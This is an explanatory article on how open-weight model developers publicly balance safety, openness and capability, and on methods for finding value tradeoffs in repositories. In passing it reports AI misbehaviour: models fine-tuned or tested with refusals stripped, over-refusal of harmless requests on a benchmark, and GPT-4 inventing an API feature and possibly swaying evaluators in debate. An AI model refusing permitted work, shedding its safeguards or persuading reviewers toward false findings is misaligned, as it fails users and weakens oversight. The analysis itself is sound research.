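# How Developers of Open-Weight AI Models Weigh Safety, Openness and Capability in Public

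## What is an open-weight model, and where do its developers leave a public record?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. People can then run the model on their own computers and change it. Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, instead send their requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls. Many early open-weight language models were built on Meta's Llama. By the end of 2025, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba seemed to have caught up with or overtaken their foreign rivals, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

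Developers who publish weights must also decide what else to publish, what users may do with the model and how much effort to put into preventing harm. They make many of these choices on public web pages, where outsiders can read and dispute them.

### Weights and derivative models

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. The architecture sets the order of these operations, and the weights are most of the numbers used in them. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, but nobody can read the training data or the developer's decisions from them.

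Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, at a fraction of the original cost. The result is a derivative model. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might train the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Model Cards*, part of the documentation of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, lists other kinds of derivatives. An adapter adds a small set of new weights to the original, a merge combines two or more models, and a quantized model stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

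Most published models are derivatives. In a talk included in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University presented an analysis of about 20,000 models on Hugging Face that turned up in searches for "open" or "open source". Toscano found that few developers start from scratch, and estimated that about 2.5% of all models on the site build on Alibaba's Qwen family. One large developer's choice can therefore carry over into thousands of other models.

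### Open weights and open source

Companies often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open source software, objects. Its Open Source AI Definition, which its board approved in October 2024, reserves the term for systems that anyone may study, modify, share, and use for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must list public and purchasable data and where to get them, but may withhold data they cannot share, such as medical records.

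An open-weight release can leave out the training code, the data and any full account of what the data contained, as the Open Source Initiative points out. When volunteers tested existing models against the Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, would probably have passed under different legal terms, according to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Its license restricts how people may use it, and the definition allows no such limits, not even a ban on weapons work. The definition also sets no safety requirement, so a model with no safeguards can qualify. The Initiative treats responsible development as a separate conversation.

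The definition remains in dispute. Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, opposed it from the start, and neither had changed position when FOSS Force (2025) asked them a year later. Brock argued that the software definition already works and that AI doesn't need its own. People also disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. Stefano Maffulli, the Open Source Initiative's director, describes open source as a threshold that a system either meets or misses (*Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, 2025). *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into three classes. It uses "completeness" for how many components a developer releases and "openness" for how permissive the components' licenses are.

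### One repository, part by part

Inkling is a model that takes in text, images and sound and produces text. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released it on July 15, 2026. Its Hugging Face repository has the site's usual tabs for the model card, the files and their versions, and the community.

The model card is the page's main document. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) sets out the model's intended uses, architecture (975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time), training data, hardware requirements, test results, safety work and known limits. The full version needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics-processor memory and the quantized version at least 600 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. The company describes the training data only broadly, as coming from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation.

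A card's file begins with a block of metadata, short labeled fields that the website uses to sort and filter models. One field names the license. Developers can pick a standard license or enter "other" and link to their own text. Inkling's license is Apache 2.0, a standard open source license that permits almost any use. Its card also links to Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which states that anyone who downloads or uses the weights, or any modified version, agrees to its conditions.

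Some developers add an access gate. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes two settings: automatic approval, which admits every user who shares contact details, and manual approval, which lets the developer decide on each person. Mistral AI, a French developer, put the text of its research license in a model card's metadata so that users would see it at the gate. Inkling's page has no gate, but Meta's SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images, has one, and rejected applicants sometimes appeal in public. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, one of them, hallowheart, cited a university affiliation and a robotics project.

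The edit history records each change to the files with its author and a short message. It shows clearly what changed but gives little evidence of why. For example, one model's log, Hugging Face's *Commit History*, includes the entries "Adding the license", "License typo" and "Update license" without giving a reason for any of them.

Users talk to developers in the Community tab through discussions and pull requests (proposed edits to the files). Hugging Face launched the feature partly so that outsiders could suggest better disclosure of ethical biases in model cards, according to its *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions*. About two days after Inkling's release, the Community tab of Hugging Face's *thinkingmachines/Inkling* contained requests for a smaller and faster version, the base model's weights and clarification of the license.

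The tab is an incomplete archive because owners can switch it off, lock threads, and edit or hide other people's comments, according to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*. Edits leave a visible history, but hiding a comment is permanent, and nobody can read it afterward. One Inkling thread on Hugging Face, titled "IT'S NOT FULLY OPEN - WEIGHT !", concerned a restriction on users in Iran. The thread is now closed, and one of its comments shows only a notice that someone hid it.

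### Other places where developers explain themselves

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) calls Hugging Face the primary site where community activity links directly to specific models, but notes that much of the discussion happens elsewhere. Developers often keep their training and running code on GitHub, where people report bugs and make requests in issue trackers. Moderation also works differently on GitHub, where readers can still expand a hidden comment, according to its *Managing disruptive comments* page. Users compare models in Reddit forums such as r/LocalLlama. The research group EleutherAI does most of its collaborative work on the chat service Discord and uses Hugging Face mainly to store weights.

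Companies often explain their reasons for releasing a model in the post announcing it. In its announcement of Inkling, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines Lab concedes that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company recommends it as a base for customization, partly because customers can fine-tune it on Tinker, the company's own service. In the model card, the company lists Tinker as a way to access Inkling and says the open release is meant to support research, fine-tuning and use in other companies' products. Someone who read only the card could miss how closely the release fits the company's business.

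### Safety, openness and capability

"Safety" covers several concerns in these records. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example to write phishing messages or plan a biological attack. Harmful output can reach a user who meant no harm, as when a chatbot encourages a delusion. Software security concerns threats to the computer system around the model, such as a downloaded file that runs malicious code. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling for help with weapons and hacking, which falls under misuse, and for flattery and manipulation, which fall under harmful output. A study that counts every use of the word "safety" would mix these concerns with one another and with ordinary bug reports.

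For openness, Choksi and colleagues propose a Dual Openness Framework with two dimensions. Use openness is the freedom to use a model without restrictions. Process openness is access to everything needed to reproduce it exactly, including the training data, the random seeds and a detailed account of the training. That is a higher bar than the Open Source AI Definition, which asks only for enough information to build something equivalent. The two dimensions give four combinations, and the authors found an example of each:

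| | Unrestricted use | Restricted use |
|---|---|---|
| **Open process** | Geneformer (gene activity) | OrangeMix (anime images) |
| **Closed process** | Whisper-large-v2 (speech recognition) | Llama 3 8B (text) |

OpenAI released Whisper under Apache 2.0 but did not release its training data or training code. Meta also withheld Llama 3's data, and it required users to accept a restrictive license and provide personal details. Models fit the categories less neatly than the definitions suggest. OrangeMix counts as process open, yet its creator acknowledges that many of its merged components derive from a leaked model. Even with Geneformer, users asked for missing code and for the original form of a dataset. Inkling's process is closed, and whether its use is open depends on how much legal force its use policy has.

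Capability is what a model can do, and developers usually report it as benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Inkling solved 77.6% and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0%. A capable model can still be unhelpful if it refuses too much, so a full account of its capability has to include the tasks it could do but declines.

### What counts as a tradeoff

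A developer makes a value tradeoff when it gives up some of one value to get more of another. With the use policy for its Inkling model, Thinking Machines Lab trades openness for safety. A user on Hugging Face argued that the model's Apache 2.0 label wrongly implies a free software project, because the policy binds everyone who fine-tunes the model. The user asked the lab to either state the extra terms openly or drop the label.

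Openness and capability conflict over training data. Some critics want the Open Source AI Definition to require developers to publish all of their training data. The Open Source Initiative says this would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed competitors could keep training on other data as well. It accepted less openness about how models are developed so that open source models could use the same kinds of data as closed ones.

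Safety and capability conflict when training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. Inkling's card reports results on FORTRESS, a benchmark that contains both kinds of request:

| Model | Safe handling of dangerous requests | Answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
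| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |

GPT 5.6 Sol scores higher than Inkling on both safety and helpfulness, so helpfulness alone does not explain Inkling's lower safety score, even though Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro look like opposite ends of a tradeoff. Better training might have improved both of Inkling's scores. Comparisons between companies cannot establish whether safety trades off against helpfulness, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards would provide stronger evidence.

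Some choices serve two values at once. Publishing training data increases process openness and lets outside auditors look for private information and bias. Other choices are mainly commercial. One Mistral AI license withholds all rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, which protects sales but does nothing to stop a small group with bad intentions. If a developer defended such a limit as a safety measure, a reader could ask what harm it would prevent and whether it covers the people likely to cause that harm. Gates are harder to judge, because the same form can screen out dangerous users and collect sales contacts. The public record shows the restriction and the stated reason, but readers usually have to infer the motive.

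### Why release cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can correct a flaw on its own servers, suspend a customer or shut the model down. Once other people hold the weights, the developer has none of these powers over their copies, and deleting the official page stops only new downloads from that page. White and colleagues list the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor or moderate use among the distinctive properties of open models.

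Soon after Inkling came out, a user posted a complete copy, xlr8harder's *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror* (2026). The user added the text of the Apache license, which the original repository had lacked, and dropped the use policy as a condition of access. The copy also reduced the edit history to a single entry. Copies can also let people bypass access restrictions. In discussions of Llama 3, Choksi and colleagues found users directing rejected applicants to copies that others had uploaded.

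Nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, so a developer can act on evidence of danger only if it has that evidence beforehand. For this reason, and because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards, Thinking Machines Lab tested versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what other open-weight models already pose. That conclusion depends on how much risk earlier releases pose and on the quality of the tests. Inkling's model card gives scores for how well the model refuses harmful requests, but none for what it could do with its refusals suppressed.

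## What did earlier studies find about values in software discussions?

Most research on values in public repositories concerns ordinary software, such as messaging apps and email programs. Researchers studying open-weight models can use its methods for finding values in what developers write, and its evidence about how developers explain their responsibility for harm. Many of the methods start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 model of human values.

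### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz defines values as the things people hold important in life. The model sorts 58 specific values, such as privacy, equality and wealth, into ten types according to the motivation behind them. The types form a circle in which neighbors support each other and opposites conflict:

| Value type | What a person who holds it wants |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently |
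| Universalism | To protect all people and nature |
| Benevolence | To help the people they are close to |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms |
| Tradition | To respect the customs of their culture or religion |
| Security | Safety and stability for themselves and society |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | To succeed by showing competence |
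| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |

Stimulation is next to self-direction on the circle. Self-direction is opposite conformity, tradition and security, because people who act independently will sometimes break with custom or take risks. Universalism and benevolence are opposite power and achievement. A 2012 revision divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

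Researchers use the circle as a coding scheme by reading a text, deciding whether it concerns a value and assigning it to a type. Perera, Mougouei and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, did this with 1,350 research papers from leading conferences and journals. In a trial run, they could connect almost any paper to some value, since all research is meant to be helpful or to add to wisdom. They therefore counted a paper only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software. By that test, 216 papers (16%) were directly relevant to values. The security type accounted for 80 of them, while 35 of the 58 specific values had no papers.

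The 16% figure reflects what researchers studied, which may differ from what developers care about. A looser test would have raised it. The coders' disagreements matter more for later work. They agreed on the type of value for 195 of the 216 papers but on the specific value for only 115. They also put 12 papers about privacy under security, although Schwartz places privacy under self-direction, and they could not match sustainability to any value on the list.

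Anyone labeling discussions of AI models by value type would have similar trouble. Openness and capability have no value types of their own, and "safety" could belong under security, universalism or conformity, depending on whom a safeguard protects and why the developer added it.

### Values in issue threads

Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues (2021) studied what developers and users wrote rather than research papers. They collected 1,097 issues from three Android apps: the private messenger Signal, the email program K-9 and the web browser Focus. About a third of the issues contained a value. The researchers sorted these values into 20 themes and described each in software terms. Privacy, freedom, usability and efficiency were the most common themes. In Schwartz's terms, the most common values were freedom of action, which is part of self-direction, and personal security.

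Those two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, but finding both in the same issue trackers does not show that anyone traded one for the other. A request for stronger encryption may be unrelated to a request for more settings.

The mix of values differed between the projects. Nurwidyantoro and colleagues suggest that an app's stated values and its functions both influence which values come up. Three apps are too few to separate the two influences. Signal, for example, both promises privacy and exists to send private messages. Privacy probably ranked high partly because of which apps were chosen.

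*Predicting open source contributor turnover from value-related discussions* compared 52 projects from the decentralized web movement, whose members want to reduce central control of the internet. The study looked for values that the movement itself professes, including respectfulness, freedom and opposition to centralized power, rather than Schwartz's types. When the share of issues about respectfulness rose, more contributors left in the following months and fewer joined. More discussion of social power predicted better retention. The study's statistical test, Granger causality, shows only that one change helps predict a later one, so something else, such as a quarrel in a private chat, could have caused both the discussion of respect and the departures.

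Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022) read 2,000 comments on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, for *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*. They judged that 315 accused a post of violating a value, most often hedonism or benevolence. The labels can fit badly. In one example, a commenter objected that spammers could use a piece of code to send thousands of unwanted emails to GitHub users. Krishtul and colleagues coded this as a violation of hedonism because spam annoys its recipients, but an AI safety researcher would call it misuse. Counting comments by Schwartz type would therefore hide one of the main concerns in decisions about releasing models.

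The value rankings also vary with the source of the data. Krishtul and colleagues cite a study of 22,119 app reviews in which benevolence and self-direction were the values users most often saw violated. Some of this variation must come from real differences between programmers and app users, but some may come from how the studies coded values.

Criticism on Stack Overflow had little visible effect. About 76% of the criticized posts received no downvotes, but this is weak evidence of approval because users lose reputation points when they downvote an answer. Stronger evidence is that posters rarely edited their posts, even though they usually responded receptively in the comments. A study that recorded only the replies would overstate how much the criticism changed.

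### Can software find values automatically?

Reading thousands of issues by hand is slow. *Integrating human values in software development using a human values dashboard* (Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that labels issues in which it detects a value. The researchers first showed a mock-up to 15 software practitioners, who named requirements documents and issue discussions as the best sources for finding values. They then trained four kinds of detector on the 1,097 labeled issues. The detectors rely mainly on how often words appear in an issue.

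In the results below, precision is the share of flagged issues that contain a value, and recall is the share of value-containing issues that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into one score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
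| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In an average test batch of 110 issues, the neural network found 27 of the 37 that contained values but also flagged 20 of the other 73. It did better than a program that flagged every issue, which would have an F1 of about 0.50, but more than four in ten of its flags were wrong. The task is difficult partly because signs of values in text are often indirect and sparse, as *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) notes.

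The detector also cannot identify which value an issue contains, because the researchers had too few examples of each value to train it. Ten other practitioners tried the finished dashboard for 10 to 15 minutes each and thought it would help them notice and prioritize issues. The researchers did not test whether the dashboard changed any decisions. One developer asked how to choose when users in China and users in the United States want different things. The dashboard could not show such a conflict, because both requests would carry the same label.

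Language models can name a value in a text and give reasons for identifying it. *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts* (Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to look for values in the documentation of mobile APIs, the interfaces through which apps use a phone's functions or other software. Experts endorsed 75% of the findings they reviewed. Discussion with ChatGPT resolved 96% of disagreements, and the experts often changed their minds. The researchers took this as a sign that the model could reveal subtleties the experts had missed, but it could also mean that the model was persuasive.

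A follow-up study gives some reason to suspect persuasion. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, used GPT-4 to search the documentation of 1,200 APIs for ways the APIs might violate users' values. Evaluators endorsed 82% of its findings, many of them only after asking for clarification or debating the model. Two people then examined 42 of the APIs without seeing the model's explanations. By their judgment, 68% of the model's findings were correct, and it caught 52% of the concerns they identified. In one case, the model read the documentation for a basic login error, invented a feature for managing user data and warned that this feature could harm the user's public image.

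In a final round of rating, 78% of the concerns that evaluators had accepted immediately turned out to be valid, compared with 68% of those they had accepted after clarification or debate. Discussion with the model may have led evaluators to accept invalid concerns, or the harder cases may have needed more discussion. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models. The study still supports having people record their own judgment before they read a model's explanation.

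Li's (2026) master's thesis, *Mining Ethical Concerns from Open-Source Project Repositories*, came closer to studying conflicts. It defined ethical concerns as tensions that arise when a development decision forces a compromise between values or between people's interests. Li derived 18 types of concern in six themes from 134 GitHub comments, then trained a classifier and ran it on 54,605 comments posted in five repositories over 36 months. Ethical concerns appeared throughout the period, and major governance events could bring a short-term rise.

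Li coded only concerns that someone stated outright. If a maintainer closed a request without comment, for example, Li did not count this as unfair unless a contributor complained. This rule avoids guesses about motives, but it misses every tradeoff that nobody mentions. Li's themes, such as honesty, or privacy and user autonomy, show what a complaint was about but not which other value took priority. To identify a tradeoff, a coder needs to find at least two values, a choice between them and evidence that serving one meant giving up some of the other.

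### How deepfake developers explained their responsibility

Developers may never state their reasons in an issue thread. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) asked about those reasons directly in interviews with 11 members of an open source project that makes deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. The participants included developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users. All were men, most were from the United States and Europe, and their median time in the project was two years. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand against unethical uses. An earlier study that they cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

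Leaders said they could not control how people used the software because of the project's license. The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use a program for any purpose and requires published derivatives to keep the same terms. "There is no reversal," one participant said. By then the choice was nearly irreversible, because changing the license would have required the consent of many anonymous past contributors. But the license doesn't explain why the leaders gave up control in the first place, since the current leaders had applied the GPL themselves, and one who complained about the lack of control had helped choose it.

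The leaders discussed adding a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes. Many participants saw no point, since anyone could delete them from the code. One disagreed, arguing that most people who want to make pornography have little interest in how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them and only very good programmers would get around it. Both sides have a point, because most users could not remove a filter, but one skilled programmer could remove it and share the result. How much a filter helps therefore depends on how easily people can find the unfiltered copy, which the project never tested.

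A leader also expected a filter to backfire by driving users to a copy of the software with no ethical rules or moderation. Another participant recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, its code spread widely. But people who disliked the project's rules could already switch to a rival deepfake project, which linked to a pornography site from its GitHub page. The project with rules still often had more than 500 users online at once.

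Many participants thought that deepfakes would spread whatever they did, because the original face-swapping code was already circulating widely and other tools could replace theirs. A leader used this argument when discussing the software's likely role in an attempt to influence an election. Those alternatives weaken the case that shutting down would have prevented much harm. Yet participants accepted that stopping would delay development, and a delay can give potential victims and lawmakers time to prepare. Participants also took credit for bringing the technology to people outside universities and companies. But if other tools would have replaced theirs, that reduces the project's credit for this access as much as its blame for the misuse.

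Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and held the user responsible. Users are responsible for what they make, but that does not clear the people who supply the tool. One participant who made the comparison conceded that face swapping has more potential for harm than Photoshop. The leaders also distinguished between uses, refusing to help with some.

Two further arguments, both about realism, conflict with each other. Some participants said that seeing many deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video, which they called inoculation. Others said that deepfakes were too crude, or too hard to make well, to fool anyone. This second argument weakens as the software improves, and the leaders were working to improve it. Neither argument addresses the harm to people whose faces appear in pornography without their consent, who can suffer even when every viewer knows the video is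 fake.

Although the leaders said they had little control, they exerted influence by publishing a statement on acceptable uses, denying technical support to people making pornography, and banning them from the project's chat server and forum. Denying support could deter some people because the software was hard to set up.

Their motives included outside pressure as well as ethics. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to this, which readers would not learn from the statements alone.

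One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. The leader could have banned them, but chose to overlook this use because the reports helped improve the program. This tradeoff between safety and capability came out in an interview.

The interviews are useful mainly as a guide to the arguments that researchers might find in other repositories. All eleven interviewees came from one project, so the interviews cannot establish how common any of these arguments is among developers, and the interviewees may have described their own conduct too favorably.

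### What carries over to model weights

The argument about removing safeguards applies to open-weight models almost unchanged, with trained refusals in place of the filter. The license argument applies less well, because a company that trained its own model can choose different terms for the next one without the consent of anonymous volunteers. Denying support would do little to stop someone who can already run and fine-tune a model without help.

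Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how software is built, such as a bug or biased data, from harms that come from how people use it. Open code helps with the first kind because outsiders can find a fault, trace it to a contributor and propose a correction. It does little about the second, because the software is working as intended. Open model weights still carry the risk of misuse and help much less with faults, because outsiders can test a model's behavior but cannot trace a harmful answer to a faulty line and the person who wrote it.

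The timing of decisions also differs. Developers revise code line by line, often in response to an open issue, so a researcher can compare a complaint with the change that followed. They usually publish a set of weights only once. By the time users start the first discussion thread, the developer has already chosen the training data, trained the model to refuse some requests and decided that it is safe enough to release. Users' comments can still affect the model card, the license or the next model, but not the decision to release this one. A developer may have debated safety at length before release even if the model's discussion page contains nothing about it.

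## How can value tradeoffs be found and measured in repositories?

Nobody appears to have counted, across many repositories, how often developers of open-weight models trade some safety, openness or capability for more of another. But researchers have mined these repositories' pages for user complaints, license conflicts and security problems, and their methods cover most of what such a count would need. Each step of a study discards some evidence, and can easily discard the arguments about values.

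### Choosing the models

Hugging Face has too many repositories for anyone to read, so most studies begin with popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), for example, started from a snapshot of 2,942,466 repositories and focused on models with more than 100 downloads.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, studied what people discuss on Hugging Face. Under each of 24 task tags, they took the top 30 models by likes, by downloads and by recent attention, which gave 1,280 models without duplicates. They kept the 60 that had at least 50 discussion threads, then removed 22 of those by hand.

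The thread requirement alone removed 95% of the candidates, and the makeup of the remaining sample affected the results. Seven of the 21 text models belonged to Meta's Llama family, which users must apply to download. Requests for access were the most common topic for text models, with 69 of 331 threads, and Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that most of those threads concerned Llama. The topic might have ranked much lower in a sample with fewer Llama models.

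A sample of popular models suits a study of influential decisions but represents typical developers poorly. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, recommend stratified sampling, which means dividing the models into groups and drawing at random from each. They group models by field (such as language or audio), file size and popularity. Five fields and four levels each of size and popularity make 80 groups, so a sample of 384 models would average about five per group. For a study of tradeoffs, it would make more sense to group models by whether they are gated, what kind of license they use and whether they are derivatives.

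A fine-tuned model's card may repeat its parent's safety section word for word, so counting both cards would count one developer's statement twice. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Hugging Face metadata to trace each model to its base models and training datasets, repeating the search until no new ones turned up. A researcher could use the same links to compare each card with its parent's and count only the passages that differ. This works only where uploaders have named the parent.

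The choice of website matters too, because a study limited to Hugging Face could miss what Chinese developers tell users at home. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) began with 15 model-sharing sites and kept the five that met its conditions, which included being public and offering a practical way to retrieve information about all their models. Three of the five, ModelScope, OpenCSG and OpenMMLab, are Chinese.

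### Collecting cards, edits and threads

Hugging Face lets programs request data directly through its *Hub API Endpoints*. Its Python library has a function that lists every discussion and pull request in a repository (Hugging Face, *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests*). Each record includes the title, author, date and status, and whether the item is a pull request. Comments require a second request. To study edits, Castaño and colleagues used HFCommunity, a downloadable database that lists the files changed in each commit, or saved edit.

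Repositories give an incomplete record of the past. Hugging Face introduced discussions only in May 2022 (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2023, *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*), so an older model may have no threads from the weeks after its release. Castaño and colleagues note that the site keeps old versions of a model card but not old download counts. Anyone who wants to know whether a gate reduced downloads must therefore record download counts before the gate goes up. Repositories that their owners deleted before the collection date won't appear, and these may include withdrawn models, which matter most to a study of safety.

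A study can also undercount documentation if its program hits a rate limit while fetching a model card and records "no card". *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* kept missing values separate for this reason. Datasets collected by others need checking too. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined one released collection of Hugging Face data and found integrity failures between its separately exported parts, some of which changed the conclusions researchers would draw from it.

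### Why labels seldom help

Researchers can't rely on the labels that GitHub project owners give issues, such as "bug" or "question", to find safety concerns, because few AI research repositories use them. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 24,953 issues from 576 repositories, each containing the official code for a paper at one of ten leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 7.81% of the repositories used labels, and only 11.42% of the issues had one. Projects that use labels tend to be busy, so a search by label would mostly return issues from a few large projects.

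The labels also describe how to handle an issue rather than which values it involves. The ten most common included "bug", "enhancement", "awaiting response" and "good first issue", and none of the ten named a value. On Hugging Face, the basic discussion record has no field for labels.

Yang and colleagues then sorted a sample of issues by hand into 13 categories. Runtime errors were the most common at 23.18%, followed by unclear instructions at 19.53%. No category covered safety, and they assigned each issue to only one category, based on the main reason someone had raised it. That rule suits a study of technical problems, but it would hide a tradeoff, which involves at least two values. Liu, Yu and colleagues allowed several labels per thread, which is a better approach for studying tradeoffs.

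### Keywords and other filters

When threads lack useful labels, researchers often search by keyword. On Hugging Face, a search for "safe" also matches "safetensors", a common file format for weights. It misses complaints that a model "refuses everything" and requests for a version without guardrails. Researchers who read only the matching threads can count the irrelevant ones, but they can't tell how many relevant ones the search missed.

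To estimate what share of the relevant threads a search found, a researcher can also read a random sample of the threads it did not flag. Suppose a search flags 500 of 10,000 threads, and 300 of those are relevant. The researcher then reads 200 of the other 9,500 and finds two relevant ones. At that rate, the search missed about 95 relevant threads and caught about 76% of the total. Because the sample contained only two relevant threads, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine tenths. Reading more of the unflagged threads would narrow the range.

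Other common filters cause more specific losses:

| Filter | Reason for it | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Drop posts under ten words | Many are empty or unclear | "Why is this gated?" and a developer's one-word refusal |
| Drop pull requests | Many are technical or automated | Proposed changes to warnings and licenses |
| Drop bots | They inflate counts | Automated edits to a card that its owner accepted |
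| Keep English only | Coders can read it | Disputes among users of Chinese models |
| Drop deleted posts | Privacy | The angriest parts of an argument |
| Drop political threads | They are off topic for a technical study | Arguments about censorship and refusals |

Liu, Yu and colleagues used the last of these to exclude r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. That made sense because they were studying technical experience, but r1-1776 would be one of the first models to include in a study of values.

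A simple language filter can misclassify posts. Yang and colleagues counted an issue as non-English if it contained any character outside the basic set used for English text. They classified 5.94% of issues as non-English this way, but the filter would also exclude an English post with an emoji or a curly quotation mark. Liu, Yu and colleagues instead used machine translation, which keeps non-English posts but may lose sarcasm or a polite refusal.

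Researchers often filter GitHub repositories by stars, which users give to projects they like. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (2026) required at least 300 stars and acknowledges that this may underrepresent small, new and experimental projects. Wang and colleagues searched only repositories with at least five stars.

Topic models, programs that group texts by similar wording, can also narrow a large archive. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) used one in *Open AI in the Wild* to sort 52,518 posts from the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. They chose 23 of the 56 topics and looked at the posts with the most comments in them. They also checked the posts that fit no topic, because some were relevant threads that mixed several subjects. An argument about whether a license makes a model safer could easily be left without a topic for the same reason.

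### How many threads to read

After filtering, there may still be thousands of threads. A standard formula gives the number to draw at random in order to estimate the share that have some feature:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, p is the expected share, and z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Since the share is unknown, researchers usually set p to 0.5, which gives the largest required sample. With a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 384.

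If the whole collection is small, a correction reduces the number:

n′ = n / (1 + (n − 1) / N)

N is the size of the collection. Liu, Yu and colleagues had 2,383 usable threads about text models, which reduces the required sample from 384 to 331. They had only 1,247 threads about models that also handle images or sound. A sample of 294 would have been enough for these, but they drew 331 to keep the two samples the same size.

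The arithmetic in published studies is worth checking. Yang and colleagues also sampled 384 issues, but their footnote gives a confidence level of 99% and an interval of 10, which would require only about 166. They probably used the usual 95% and 5. The mistake does no harm, since the sample is larger than the stated settings require.

The margin of 5 points is a bigger problem for anyone studying tradeoffs because it is too wide to measure rare events. Only four of Liu, Yu and colleagues' 662 threads concerned bias or content moderation. Three of those were among the 331 threads about text models, a share of 0.9%, but the true share could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2.6%. So few cases are enough to show that the topic is uncommon, but not to compare companies or years.

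One remedy is to read every thread that a broad keyword search flags and one in twenty of the rest, then count each thread from the second group twenty times when estimating totals. This yields many more relevant cases than even sampling would for the same amount of reading. Without this weighting, conflicts over values would look far more common than they are.

### A record for one decision

Since a tradeoff involves a choice, it helps to make the unit of study an episode, meaning one decision and the discussion around it. Two episodes can occur in the same thread, and one can extend across a thread, a model card edit and a company blog post.

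In a made-up example, a user asks a small lab to remove the access gate from its language model. The user needs the model for a class, has waited nine days for approval and argues that the license already allows any use. Another user adds that an ungated copy is available elsewhere. A lab employee replies that the lab wants to screen for misuse while it finishes testing, but agrees that approval takes too long. Two weeks later, the lab changes the gate to approve everyone who fills in the form.

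| Field | What to record | Entry for the made-up thread |
|---|---|---|
| Values in conflict | The values people mention, and who mentions them | Openness (user) and safety from misuse (lab) |
| Options | Every course of action that someone raised | Remove the gate, keep manual approval |
| Decision | What changed, or that nothing did | Gate kept, approval made automatic |
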